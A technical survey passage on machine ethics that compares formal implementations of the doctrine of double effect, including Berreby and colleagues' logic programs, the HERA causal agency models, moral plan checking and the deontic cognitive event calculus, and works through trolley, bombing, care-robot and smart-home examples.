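The trolley stories use only the second rule. Each of the other rules needs a desirable event, and these stories have none because no event in them brings anyone to life. The first rule distinguishes the two bombers. The terror raid is impermissible if we write down that the civilians' deaths are a precondition for demoralising the enemy, that demoralisation is a precondition for surrender, and that surrender brings peace, which we add to the list of rights. In the strategic bomber's story, surrender depends on the loss of the factory instead. The civilians still die, but nothing good follows from their deaths, so the rule doesn't apply. The same rules cover trolleys and bombs, which is an advance on programs that need new ending rules for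 every kind of story.

The two rules about food convoys cannot work as printed. `Prevents(A,E1)` is true only if the convoy never arrives, whereas `Prevents(E1,E2)` and `Consequence(E1,E2)` are true only if it does. The program has no relation that starts from the absence of an event. A modeller can avoid this problem by adding starvation as a separate bad event, so that the first two rules apply.

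The second rule also misses some harmful means. In a variant of the case of the man too light to stop the trolley, an automatic brake replaces the shocked passenger and engages when the trolley kills someone. The man's death triggers the brake, which saves the five, so his death is a means to saving them. But the rule requires the harmful event itself to break the chain that leads to the five. Here the braking, a harmless event, breaks it, so the program permits the push. Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual query would catch this case, because without the death the brake would not engage and the five would die.

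### Switch and push in one scene

Berreby and colleagues test the program on a scene that contains both dilemmas. Five people are on `main(4)`, one person is on `side(3)`, and one is on the bridge. A choice rule makes the agent perform exactly one of the two actions at time 0, so doing nothing is not an option. A constraint then deletes every answer set in which the agent does something impermissible. With the constraint switched off, the two runs go as follows:

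| Time | Throwing the switch | Pushing the man onto `main(2)` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The trolley moves to `side(0)` | The man lands on `main(2)`, and the trolley runs to `main(1)` |
| 1 | It runs to `side(1)` | It runs to `main(2)` |
| 2 | It runs to `side(2)` | It crashes into the man, who dies |
| 3 | It runs to `side(3)` | |
| 4 | It crashes into the person there, who dies | |

In each run the solver derives one fact about prevention. For the switch it is

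`prevents(switch, crash(group1, main(4)))`

and for the push it is

`prevents(crash(group3, main(2)), crash(group1, main(4)))`.

Here `group1` is the five and `group3` is the man from the bridge. In the first run, the agent's action prevents the crash with the five, while in the second, another crash prevents it, and that crash is undesirable. Because that crash is a consequence of the push, the second rule makes the push impermissible. The crash on the side track prevents nothing, and the switch also passes the proportionality condition, since one person dies instead of five. Once the constraint is back on, only one answer set remains, in which the agent throws the switch.

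(The printed run contains an oddity. At time 0 the trolley also runs forward from `main(0)` while the switch is moving it to the side track, so at time 1 it is in two places. The solver discards the duplicate because its next run loses out to the one on the side track, though the printed rules don't include the priority that this needs. The verdict is unaffected.)

### One rule for intention and means

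The program has no separate rule for the second condition, right intention. Berreby and colleagues reason that anyone who uses an event as a means intends it, and that an unintended side effect cannot be a means. They write that this condition and the ban on using harm as a means are therefore computationally equivalent "unless intentions are explicitly modelled". But people also intend their ends, and a harm can produce a good result that nobody planned.

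As a result, the program ignores the intentions of the two unusual strategic bombers described earlier. It permits the raid by the pilot with a grudge, because the deaths he wants lead to nothing good. It forbids the raid on the empty factory, because the civilian deaths end the war, even though they were not part of that pilot's plan. Mangan's wording of the third condition supports the second verdict, but if we read the rule that way, we can no longer use it to learn anything about the pilot's intentions.

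The merger also leaves the program without a record of what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose that Hank throws the switch, the man on the side track dies, and a hospital transplants his heart into a patient. If health is among the rights, the transplant is a desirable event and the death is one of its preconditions, so the first rule makes throwing the switch impermissible. Without the patient, throwing the switch would be permissible, though Hank's reasons and the fate of the five would be the same. The rule applies if *any* good comes of the harm, whereas the doctrine is about the good that the agent is trying to bring about. A modeller could avoid this problem by naming the goal, as Pereira and Saptawijaya's programmer does in each query, but then the programmer again makes part of the moral judgement.

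### A framework with exchangeable parts

Two years later, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia divided the program into four models in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017). An action model works out what happens, a causal model traces the causal links, a model of the Good assigns values to events, and a model of the Right determines which actions are permissible. The model of the Right can contain double effect, act utilitarianism, a simple version of Kant's ban on using people merely as means, or any of several other principles. The agent also simulates each action separately, so the program can compare the options.

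In their demonstration, a doctor must choose among three experimental treatments, each for a group of 100 patients. Under the third, Gamma, 30 of the 50 cured patients recover only because they receive organs from the 30 who die.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Double effect, if good means helping | Double effect, if good means respecting the right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | Impermissible | Permissible |
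| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | Permissible | Permissible |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | Impermissible | Impermissible |

In the causal model, the killings lead to the organs, which lead to the cures, so Gamma fails the means test whatever the doctor values. Alpha's verdict depends on the model of the Good. If only cures count as good, Alpha scores 15 − 20 = −5. If every patient whose right to life remains intact counts as good, the unchanged patients count too, and Alpha scores 15 + 65 − 20 = 60. The advantage of separate modules is that the programmer can change the values without changing the means test.

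The new version also drops `Prevents`, so its rules for double effect use only the relation of consequence. If we put the old trolley scene into the printed rules, each action has one morally relevant consequence, a death. The means rule applies to neither action, and the rule that sums good and bad effects forbids both. To recover the verdict that Hank may throw the switch, a programmer would have to restore `Prevents` or add an event that represents the rescue.

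The double-effect rules still omit intention, though the framework can represent it. The Kantian rule relies on facts of the form `aim(A,E)`, which the programmer writes by hand to state that the aim of action *A* is to bring about event *E*. In the medical example, the doctor's aim in giving a treatment is to cure. A further rule forbidding any action with a bad event among its aims would rule out the action of the pilot with the grudge. Berreby and colleagues did not add one. They acknowledge that intention is "only handled implicitly" and leave its explicit treatment to future work.

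### Testing a link against other choices

The same group brought prevention back in a causal model proposed as a supplement to the framework. In *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018), the causal relation depends on whether a chain ends in an automatic event or in somebody's choice. An event can *cause* or *prevent* an automatic event, but it can only *enable* or *exclude* a choice. John causes the harm if he harms Sam himself, but if he tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John has enabled Pat's action. The model also covers omissions and plans of several actions.

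The distinction between causing and enabling helps divide responsibility, but it creates a difficulty for double effect. A government's surrender is a choice, so under the new definitions the civilians' deaths only enable it. The 2015 relation `Consequence` covered both causing and enabling. Anyone who rebuilds the means test on the 2018 relations must decide whether a harm that enables a good decision counts as a means. If only causing counts, terror bombing passes the test.

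Berreby and colleagues then add tests that rerun the story with different choices:

- *Counterfactual validity*: if the agent had chosen otherwise and other choices had stayed the same as far as possible, would the outcome have been different?
- *Cruciality*: was the agent's choice the only one that could have led to the outcome?
- *Extrinsic necessity*: was the outcome unavoidable even without the agent's choice?
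- *Elicited necessity*: did the agent's choice make the outcome unavoidable?

The first test handles the boulder case. In the simulation where Hank leaves the switch alone, the trolley hits the boulder and the five survive, so the claim that he prevented their deaths is not counterfactually valid. But the program applies these tests only to actions and omissions. It can check whether the five's survival depended on Ian shoving the man, but not whether it depended on the collision, which is an automatic event. The harm at issue in double effect is often an automatic event too.

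The automatic brake also remains a problem, because the text and the code don't match. According to the text, an event that causes a second event also prevents whatever the second one prevents. This definition correctly implies that the light man's death prevents the crash with the five. But the printed rule passes along only causing and enabling, not preventing.

### Two factories and one lake

A later version, *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021), is named for action, causality and ethics. It allows several actions at once and specifies which facts each ethical principle requires beyond the description of events. Sarmiento and colleagues then added a new account of causation to the framework, designed for results that have more causes than necessary.

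Their example is a village that gets its water from a lake. A factory that makes loudspeakers and a factory that makes life-saving medicines both produce waste, and the plant that should clean the medicine factory's waste has broken down. Either factory's waste alone would make the water untreatable. If both start production at the same time, then under the but-for test, neither counts as a cause of the shortage, since the other would have caused it anyway.

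Sarmiento and colleagues instead use the *NESS test* of the legal scholar Richard Wright. A condition is a cause of a result if it was a necessary element of a set of actual earlier conditions that was sufficient for the result. The speaker factory's production was sufficient by itself. The medicine factory's production and the broken cleaning plant were sufficient together, and each was necessary for the pair to be sufficient. Both factories are therefore causes under this test.

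For a single fluent *l*, the formal version is short. An event *e* at time *t* is a direct cause of *l* being true at a later time $t_l$ if and only if

$$S(t)\not\models l,\qquad S(t)\triangleright\{e\}\models l,\qquad S(t')\models l\ \text{ for all } t<t'\le t_l.$$

$S(t)$ is the state of the world at time *t*, and $S(t)\triangleright\{e\}$ is the state that would result from *e*. So the fluent was false, the event made it true, and it stayed true. When an event has alternative preconditions joined by "or", the definition includes the causes of each alternative that actually held. The program then traces each event back to whatever triggered it, until it reaches an agent's choice or the initial state.

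The requirement that the fluent was false beforehand matters when the speaker factory starts first. The lake is already over the limit when the medicine factory's waste arrives, so the second discharge doesn't make the fluent true, and only the speaker factory is a cause of the shortage. The 2015 rules lack this requirement, so if we gave each factory its own discharge event, `Consequence` would link both to the shortage, because it checks only that the lake is polluted after each discharge.

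The same reasoning resolves Pereira and Saptawijaya's case of the two allies who bomb civilians together. If both countries' killings happen at once, each country's killings count as a cause of the surrender, and the programmer no longer has to group them in advance. Sarmiento and colleagues also prove that their answer set program is sound and complete for conditions in a standard form, so for these conditions it derives a causal link exactly when one exists under their definition.

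Sarmiento and colleagues keep this causal inquiry apart from questions of blame, applying the 2015 division between facts and ethics more strictly. In another example, a man is strapped to electrodes in a circuit with three parallel switches. One person closes the second switch, and a moment later another closes the third while somebody turns on the power. All three actions are causes of the shock, even though closing the second switch and turning on the power would have been enough. Whether the person who closed the third switch deserves less blame because the second was already closed is, for them, a question of policy.

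Sarmiento and colleagues leave prevention to future work, though they say it appears indispensable to ethical reasoning. The footbridge case shows why it is needed. "The five are alive" is true throughout, so under their definition its only cause is the initial state. The collision that saves the five is not among the causes of their survival, so a means test built on this definition alone would treat the pushed man's death as a side effect.

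## Reading means and side effects off structural equations: causal agency models and plans

Structural equations need no special relation for prevention. The survival of the five is one value of a variable, as a death is, so we can intervene to find out what it depended on. Martin Mose Bentzen of the Technical University of Denmark used such equations in 2016 to state the doctrine of double effect for robots. With Felix Lindner and Bernhard Nebel of the University of Freiburg, he then built HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library for judging actions by several ethical principles.

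### Bentzen's semantics and a robot with two people to save

*The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (Bentzen, 2016) gives the doctrine a formal semantics in which an action is permissible exactly when a certain formula is true in a model of the situation. The models represent choices using the philosopher John Horty's logic of agency, in which each agent picks one action at a single moment, and represent consequences using Pearl's causal graphs. In a companion abstract, *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (Bentzen, 2016), the agents' actions are the roots of the graph and determine everything else in it. An intention is a set of consequences, and any consequence outside it is an unintended side effect.

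Bentzen tried this on a dilemma from experiments by the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues. Their robot tries to stop people, played by other robots, from falling into a hole. The dilemma arises when two people head for the hole at once and the robot may have time to reach only one. Let $a_1$ mean that the robot goes to the person on the left and $a_2$ that it goes to the person on the right, and let $L$ and $R$ mean that the left-hand and the right-hand person falls. The simplest equations are

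$$L:=\neg a_1,\qquad R:=\neg a_2,$$

where $:=$ means "is true exactly when" and $\neg$ means "not". If the robot goes left, the person on the right falls. That person would also have fallen if the robot had stood still, so going left did not cause the fall. Nor is the fall a means to the rescue, because if we hold $R$ false, the person on the left still survives. On these equations double effect permits going left and, by the same reasoning, going right. It gives the robot no reason to prefer one to the other.

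For most civilian machines, including autonomous vehicles and many rescue robots, Bentzen prefers a rule stricter than double effect, under which an action should improve matters for most of the people involved and make them worse for nobody. He would relax this to double effect in military settings and in disasters where many lives are at stake, and to simple utilitarianism in very remote cases. He acknowledges that precise criteria for telling these contexts apart are hard to find.

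### What a causal agency model contains

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, call their description of a situation a *causal agency model*. It has six parts:

- $A$, the actions;
- $C$, the possible consequences, each of which is true or false;
- $F$, an equation for each consequence;
- $I$, a list for each action of what the agent intends by it;
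- $u$, a whole number for the value of each action and consequence;
- $W$, the options, each of which makes exactly one action true.

The equations may not be circular, so the choice of an option fixes the value of every consequence. Each list of intentions must include the action itself, may include only consequences that the action influences, and may not contain both a statement and its negation. Within those limits, the modeller writes down whatever the agent is supposed to intend, and HERA takes the list as given.

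The causal test is the but-for test. A fact $y$ is a but-for cause of $\varphi$ in model $M$ under option $w$ if and only if

$$M,w\models y\wedge\varphi\qquad\text{and}\qquad M_{\{\neg y\}},w\models\neg\varphi.$$

Here $M_{\{\neg y\}}$ is the model after an intervention that makes $y$ false. HERA's version of double effect permits an action if it meets five conditions:

1. The action's own utility is not negative.
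2. Nothing the agent intends has negative utility.
3. Something the agent intends has positive utility.
4. No consequence with negative utility is a but-for cause of one with positive utility.
5. The utilities of the consequences that the action causes add up to more than zero.

This definition separates intention from means, unlike the 2015 program of Berreby and colleagues. If one pilot wants the factory's neighbours dead, we can add their deaths to his intentions, and his raid then fails the second condition. The pilot who bombs the empty factory has no such intention listed, but his raid fails the fourth condition because the deaths actually bring about the surrender. HERA cannot infer the first pilot's intention if the modeller forgets to list it.

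However, the fourth condition, like the 2015 program, counts good consequences the agent did not aim at, so it also forbids Hank from throwing the switch in the heart transplant case.

### The trolley and the lie

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel publish models of three dilemmas. The first is Bystander. In the second, a care robot gets the elderly Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that its owners will send it to the junkyard unless he starts. In the third, an overloaded boat will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throws the biggest man into the sea, which would save the other three. The table omits the action itself from the list of intentions, and $\vee$ means "or".

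| Action $a$ | Equations | Utilities | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | One person dies: $c_1:=a$<br>Five people die: $c_2:=\neg a$ | $u(c_1)=-1$, $u(\neg c_1)=1$<br>$u(c_2)=-5$, $u(\neg c_2)=5$ | $\neg c_2$ |
| Lie to Mr Smith | He has a false belief: $c_1:=a$<br>He is motivated: $c_2:=c_1$<br>He exercises: $c_3:=c_2$<br>He is healthy: $c_4:=c_3$ | $u(c_1)=-1$<br>$u(c_4)=5$, $u(\neg c_4)=-5$ | $c_4$ |
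| Throw the man overboard | The boat sinks: $c_1:=\neg a$<br>The man dies: $c_2:=a\vee c_1$<br>The other three die: $c_3:=c_1$ | $u(c_2)=-1$, $u(\neg c_2)=1$<br>$u(c_3)=-3$, $u(\neg c_3)=3$ | $\neg c_3$ |

Throwing the switch is neutral in itself, and the bystander intends only the survival of the five, so the first three conditions hold. So does the fourth, because $c_2$ does not depend on $c_1$. The action causes one death and prevents five, for a total of −1 + 5 = 4, and it is permissible. (The printed definition speaks of consequence variables, but the sum only works if negated ones such as $\neg c_2$ count as consequences too.)

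To turn this into Footbridge, we would replace the second equation with $c_2:=\neg c_1$, and the push would then fail the fourth condition.

The lie fails the fourth condition in the same way. If we remove the false belief, Mr Smith has no motivation, does not exercise and is not healthy. A consequence worth −1 has led to one worth 5, which the condition forbids however large the benefit. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel offer a second model for people who think lying is wrong in itself. It assigns the −1 to the action instead of the belief, so the lie fails the first condition.

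### The man overboard

HERA's double effect principle forbids only one of the three actions, the lie. It permits throwing the man overboard, which many people would expect it to forbid. HERA returns "not applicable" for refraining in all three dilemmas, because refraining has no direct consequences in these models.

If the crew throws the man out, $a$ is true. The boat stays afloat ($c_1$ is false), the man dies ($c_2$ is true) and the other three live ($c_3$ is false). To find out whether the action caused his death, we make $a$ false. The boat now sinks, so $c_1$ is true, and since $c_2$ is true if either $a$ or $c_1$ is, the man dies anyway. The action therefore did not cause his death. To find out whether his death saved the others, we keep $a$ true and make $c_2$ false. The boat still floats, because the equation for $c_1$ contains only $a$, and the three still live, so his death is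 not a means to saving them. The total under the fifth condition is 3, since the man's death doesn't count among the things the crew caused.

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel notice that the verdict seems to conflict with the fourth condition, and reply that throwing the man out is not a but-for cause of his death. That is correct but does not explain the verdict, because the fourth condition concerns the link from the harm to the good, not from the action to the harm. Suppose that the man has a life jacket, which he would have time to put on if the boat sank but not if the crew threw him out. His equation becomes $c_2:=a$, and the crew now kills someone who would otherwise have lived. The survival of the other three still doesn't depend on $c_2$, and the total is 3 − 1 = 2, so HERA would permit this too.

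The three are saved because the man's weight is off the boat, but the model has no variable for that apart from the action. If we added a variable for "the man is in the sea", gave it negative utility and made the boat's fate depend on it, the same action would be impermissible. This is the closeness problem again. The modeller of the lie assigned the −1 to a step in the causal chain that leads to the good result, whereas the modeller of the boat assigned it to a side effect with no further consequences in the model.

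### A house that would not evacuate

The same choice caught out a group of programmers who were not trying to construct a puzzle. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home controlled by Juno, a reimplementation of HERA. Juno adds background variables for facts that the agent does not control, such as whether there is a fire. In the example there is a fire at night, and the house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Its equations include:

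- `lights_on := turn_lights_on`
- `people_can_see := lights_on ∨ daylight`
- `people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt ∧ people_can_see`
- `people_are_safe := people_leave_house ∨ ¬danger_in_house`

Safety is worth 10. Because lighting uses electricity, the programmers gave `lights_on` a utility of −1. They expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone, but Juno ruled this out. Without the lights nobody could see, nobody would leave and nobody would be safe, so a bad consequence was a means to a good one. (The simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print also breaks the conditions on intention. It lists the lights being on as something the house intends, despite the −1, and does not list anyone's safety.)

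The researchers who first presented Juno could not agree on how to fix the example. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. In equations, we could add `electricity_used := lights_on`, move the −1 to the new variable and give `lights_on` a utility of zero. If we then make `electricity_used` false, people can still see and leave, so using electricity is a side effect.

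This is a sensible description of a light bulb, but the same repair would also excuse the lie. We could say that deceiving Mr Smith is bad because it shows him disrespect, rather than because it gives him a false belief, write $c_5:=c_1$ for the disrespect, and assign it the −1. His health does not depend on $c_5$, so the robot is permitted to lie. The two repairs have the same form, and HERA's definitions provide no way to tell the good one from the bad one, so someone has to decide whether the false belief is itself the harm.

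Dennis and Fisher use the example to argue that it isn't enough for the people affected to approve a system's values in advance. The house's rules look harmless, and many readers would miss the consequence. So they also tried to verify formally that the house always evacuates in a fire, whatever the time of day and other background conditions.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) makes the related complaint that a human has to build HERA's causal models beforehand and the agent cannot revise them when circumstances change. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel acknowledge this burden and reduce part of it by letting a robot learn which consequences people value. They also note that their models do not represent the people affected. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) adds these people to HERA so that it can apply Kant's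 rule against treating someone merely as a means. That rule concerns the use of people rather than harms.

### From single actions to plans

A robot usually has to carry out several actions in a row, and an action that looks acceptable by itself may be part of an objectionable plan. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends the approach to whole plans. As in the programs of Berreby and colleagues, actions have preconditions and effects, and some events are automatic, though here the automatic events occur at set times. A *fact* is a variable with a value, such as "the man = dead", and the plan's goal is a list of facts that should hold at the end.

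The goal takes the place of HERA's list of intentions. Under double effect it must contain at least one good fact and no bad ones. No action in the plan may be bad in itself, and the utilities of all the facts in the final state must add up to more than zero. That leaves the means test, which Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel distinguish carefully from a test of whether the plan caused harm at all:

- *Did the plan cause the harm?* Take a bad fact that holds at the end. Replace some of the plan's actions with doing nothing, and run what is left. If any selection of actions can be dropped so that the bad fact no longer holds at the end, the plan caused avoidable harm.
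- *Was the harm a means?* Keep all the actions, but delete the bad fact from the effects of some of them. If any such selection of deletions leaves part of the goal unachieved, the bad fact was a means to it.

The first test defines a stricter principle, "do no harm", and only the second belongs to double effect. In both tests, if a change makes a later action impossible, the program skips that action and continues with the next.

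The 2018 workshop version of the paper illustrates the deletions with a robot that serves tea. Its plan is to announce tea, serve Bob and then serve Alice. The announcement makes both of them want tea, and the robot can serve only someone who wants it. If we delete "Bob wants tea" from the effects of the announcement, the robot skips Bob, but Alice still gets her tea. Bob's wanting tea is therefore a means to Bob getting tea but not to Alice getting tea, even though it comes before both.

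In the trolley case, the plan is to pull a lever. The trolley then moves onto the side track and kills the man there. If we delete his death from the effects of that event, the five are still alive, so the plan passes, with a total utility of 5 − 1 = 4. In the footbridge case, the plan is to push the man, which changes his state from "on the bridge" to "dead on the track". If we delete that effect, he remains on the bridge and the trolley kills the five, so his death is a means. The model has no state in which he is alive on the track, so deleting his death also removes the obstacle. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel also give pushing a utility of −1, so the plan fails the first condition, which pushing passed in the program of Berreby and colleagues.

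The heart transplant is no longer a problem because the means test now applies only to the goal. If Hank's goal is that the five survive, the patient's recovery is not part of it, so the death on the side track is a side effect whatever the hospital does afterwards.

### Why the program has to try every selection

To find out whether an effect is a means, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel try deleting every possible selection of its occurrences, because deleting only one at a time, or always deleting all of them, can give the wrong answer. Suppose that a plan lights a room with both a lamp and a candle so that someone can see an object. The object stays visible if we delete the light from either one, so only by deleting both can we tell that the light was a means. Now suppose that a plan presses a toggle switch twice, which returns a lamp to its starting state. Deleting both presses leaves the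 lamp in that state, whereas deleting one does not.

This handles some of the cases that defeat a simple but-for test. If a plan contains two terror raids, either of which would be enough to make the enemy surrender, and both make the fact "civilians = dead" true, the program deletes both and classifies the deaths as a means. Pereira and Saptawijaya had to group such harms by hand. But the program's grouping works only if the harms are the same fact. If the modeller writes separate facts for the dead of each town, the program deletes one at a time, the other still brings about the surrender, and neither counts as a means.

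The two tests can also disagree when a plan uses a harm as a means without causing any avoidable harm. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel prove with an abstract example that such plans exist. Suppose a patient will die tonight whatever anyone does, and a surgeon kills him this morning so that his heart can save someone else at noon. If we drop the killing from the plan, the patient is still dead by the end of the day, so the plan passes "do no harm". If we keep the killing but delete the death from its effects, there is no heart at noon, so double effect forbids the plan. The man in the boat also dies either way, but his death doesn't help anyone, so the crew may throw him out.

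Both tests miss a harm that is over before the plan ends, because they cover only bad facts in the final state. For example, a plan to take a hostage, collect a concession and release the hostage unharmed leaves no captive at the end. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel suggest adding a fact that becomes true when a harm occurs and stays true from then on. That would repair the test for causing harm but not the means test. The concession depends on the hostage being captive, not on the added fact, so the plan still reaches its goal if we delete that fact. To repair the means test, the modeller would have to make the concession depend on the added fact.

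Checking a plan against double effect is *co-NP-complete*, which means that a single damaging selection quickly proves a plan impermissible. Confirming that a plan is permissible is harder, and every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the plan's length. The utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete, and so probably harder than the double effect check, because it has to compare the plan's result with every state the agent could have reached.

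### Explaining verdicts and searching for better plans

HERA records which conditions an action meets and which it violates, and Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel built a robot, IMMANUEL, that explains these results in speech. It can say that double effect forbids a lie because the lie would use a bad means. The workshop paper on plans proposes that a planner could similarly explain why it preferred one plan to another by naming the principle that the rejected plan violates. Lindner's list of publications includes a 2019 paper with Katrin Möllney on extracting the reasons for such verdicts, and a 2020 journal version of the work on plans.

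Checking a finished plan is less useful than finding a permissible one. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a student project at Freiburg, modifies a standard search method, A\*, to find plans that are permissible under the "do no harm" principle. A\* extends whichever partial plan has the best estimated score, and Benninger added a penalty for avoidable harm. He tested it on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player pushes crates onto target squares. In his version the player can also crush a cat, or leave a crate on a railway line and cause a train crash.

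In one puzzle, ordinary A\* found a five-step plan that killed the cat, while the shortest permissible plan that Benninger's programs found took 22 steps. A version that checked ethics only after reaching a solution found the 22-step plan in less than a second. When Benninger added a train crash that nobody could prevent, the same version needed about 14 minutes. Since the final state now always contained something bad, the program had to show that no selection of the 22 steps would have avoided it, and there are $2^{22}$ (more than four million) of these.

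Benninger also found that the verdict can depend on how the programmer writes the actions. The player can still perform a general action such as "move right" after skipping an earlier step, but if each action is written as "move from this square to that one", skipping one step can make all the later ones impossible. The program may then fail to find a shorter, harmless sequence and approve a plan that it should reject. Benninger left the ban on harm as a means for future work, but the means test skips impossible actions in the same way, so it should be able to produce the same mistake.

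## Representing the agent's beliefs and intentions: the deontic cognitive event calculus

HERA takes the agent's intentions from a list that the modeller writes, and the planning version derives them from the goal. The 2015 program of Berreby and colleagues does not represent intentions. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) argue that such approaches represent too little, because the doctrine concerns an agent's state of mind. They use the *deontic cognitive event calculus* (DCEC), a logic with operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation, to derive what an agent intends from what it believes it ought to do.

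### The killer and the knife

Their case for the operators rests on a small detective story. An agent *a* knows that the killer is whoever owns the knife. Moe owns the knife, but *a* does not know that Moe is the killer. Suppose we write "knows" as an ordinary predicate $K$ in first-order logic, the standard logic of objects, their properties, "all" and "some". Then we can argue as follows:

1. $K(a,\,Killer(owner(knife)))$ (given)
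2. $\neg K(a,\,Killer(Moe))$ (given)
3. $Moe=owner(knife)$ (given)
4. $K(a,\,Killer(Moe))$ (from 1 and 3)
5. Contradiction (from 2 and 4)

The story is possible, so something is wrong with the logic. First-order logic is *extensional*, which means we can swap expressions that refer to the same thing anywhere they appear. That works for "Moe is tall" but not for statements about what somebody knows. An *intensional* logic (with an *s*) blocks the swap inside operators such as "knows that" and "intends that".

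The same problem affects the doctrine directly. Suppose the strategic bomber intends to destroy the factory and doesn't know that it is also the neighbourhood's air-raid shelter. If "intends" were an ordinary predicate, we could swap the two descriptions and conclude that he intends to destroy the shelter.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord direct this objection at the logic programs of Pereira and Saptawijaya and of Berreby and colleagues, warning that extensional systems "can quickly generate inconsistencies" when they deal with knowledge or intention. But those programs contain no predicate for what anyone knows, so nothing in them corresponds to step 1. They would not reach step 4 either, because they treat different expressions, such as `moe` and `owner(knife)`, as different things. The contradiction therefore does not affect their verdicts on trolleys and bombers. The objection does apply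 to extending such a program to agents who know a person under one description and not another.

They also complain that these programs are not expressive enough, because the doctrine has to quantify over utilities as well as objects. Their tests involve three people and two utility values, too few to show whether the added expressiveness is necessary.

### What the logic adds

DCEC adds operators to the event calculus, whose fluents, events and times are as before. $\mathbf{K}(a,t,\varphi)$ means that agent *a* knows at time *t* that $\varphi$, and $\mathbf{B}$, $\mathbf{D}$ and $\mathbf{I}$ work in the same way for belief, desire and intention. $\mathbf{O}(a,t,\varphi,\chi)$ means that in situation $\varphi$ the agent ought to see to it that $\chi$. Operators can be nested, for example to express that Ian believes that Victor intends something.

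Many logics define knowledge through possible worlds, so that an agent knows whatever is true in every world it cannot rule out. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject this approach and define each operator by rules of inference. For example, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent also believes it. Under another rule, an agent knows everything it could prove from what it knows. People don't meet this standard, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think it is a reasonable idealisation for organisations and other deliberate agents.

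They give no comparable rule for intention. A rule that made the agent intend everything it expected to follow from its intentions would be incompatible with the doctrine, because the agent would then intend every foreseen side effect.

A theorem prover called ShadowProver finds the proofs. Before it passes a problem to an ordinary first-order prover, it replaces each formula that begins with an operator with a single opaque symbol, called its "shadow". In the knife story, the first two premises become something like $P$ and $\neg Q$. The statement that Moe owns the knife then cannot be applied to them, because neither symbol contains a name. ShadowProver alternates between this step and applying the rules for the operators.

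### The conditions in symbols

Let $\Gamma$ be the background, a set of formulae that can include the physics of the case and what the agent knows and believes. The agent *a* performs action $\alpha$ at time *t* in situation $\sigma$, and we look ahead to a horizon *H*. The action starts the fluents in $\alpha_I$ and ends those in $\alpha_T$. The utility of fluent *f* at time *y* is $\mu(f,y)$, which is positive for good fluents and negative for bad ones. We write $\Gamma\vdash\varphi$ when $\varphi$ can be proved from the background.

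*F1.* The action is not forbidden. The background does not prove that the agent ought to refrain:

$$\Gamma\not\vdash\mathbf{O}\big(a,t,\sigma,\neg happens(action(a,\alpha),t)\big)$$

*F2.* The net utility is greater than some positive threshold $\gamma$:

$$\Gamma\vdash\sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{f\in\alpha_I}\mu(f,y)-\sum_{f\in\alpha_T}\mu(f,y)\Big)>\gamma$$

*F3a.* The agent intends at least one good effect. At some time *y* after *t* and up to the horizon, this is either a good fluent $f_g$ that the action starts or the absence of a bad fluent $f_b$ that it ends:

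$$\Gamma\vdash\exists f_g\in\alpha_I\;\mathbf{I}(a,t,Holds(f_g,y))\;\lor\;\exists f_b\in\alpha_T\;\mathbf{I}(a,t,\neg Holds(f_b,y))$$

*F3b.* The agent intends no bad effect. For every bad fluent $f_b$ that the action starts, every good fluent $f_g$ that it ends and every such time *y*:

$$\Gamma\not\vdash\mathbf{I}(a,t,Holds(f_b,y))\quad\text{and}\quad\Gamma\not\vdash\mathbf{I}(a,t,\neg Holds(f_g,y))$$

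*F4.* No bad effect is a means ($\rhd$) to a good one. For every bad fluent $f_b$ and good fluent $f_g$ that hold at times $t_1$ and $t_2$ after the action:

$$\Gamma\vdash\neg\rhd\big(Holds(f_b,t_1),\,Holds(f_g,t_2)\big)$$

Three parallel versions of F4 cover effects that consist in a fluent's *not* holding, such as a man's not being dead.

The preprint's formula for F1 has $\neg\mathbf{O}$ where the one above has $\mathbf{O}$. With the extra negation, an action passes unless the background proves that it is *not* forbidden. A forbidden action would then pass and an expressly permitted one would fail, which contradicts the sentence next to the formula. If the background doesn't prove whether an action is forbidden, the action passes under both versions.

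A rider to F3a requires F2 to hold even when we leave out every good effect except the intended one, so an unintended benefit cannot justify a harm. Read strictly, F2 and F3a do not count preventing a death as a good effect, because the action neither starts nor ends the death. The program must count prevented deaths in some other way to produce the reported results.

F3b requires that no proof of a bad intention exists, but no general procedure can establish that a first-order formula has no proof. A program therefore has to stop searching at some point and treat the formula as unprovable. If a harmful intention takes longer to derive than the time allowed, the action passes F3b.

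### Deleting the victim from the story

The event calculus has no way to express that one effect is a means to another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add the operator $\rhd$ for this and define it by a procedure. To test whether a harm *f* is a means to a good effect *g*, the program does the following:

1. It collects the names that occur in *f*. For the fluent $dead(P_3)$ the only name is $P_3$. The set is written $\odot(f)$.
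2. It deletes from $\Gamma$ every formula that contains one of those names. What remains is written $\otimes(\Gamma,\odot(f))$.
3. It checks whether the remaining formulae prove that the good effect fails to occur:

$$\otimes(\Gamma,\odot(f))\vdash\neg Holds(g,t_2)$$

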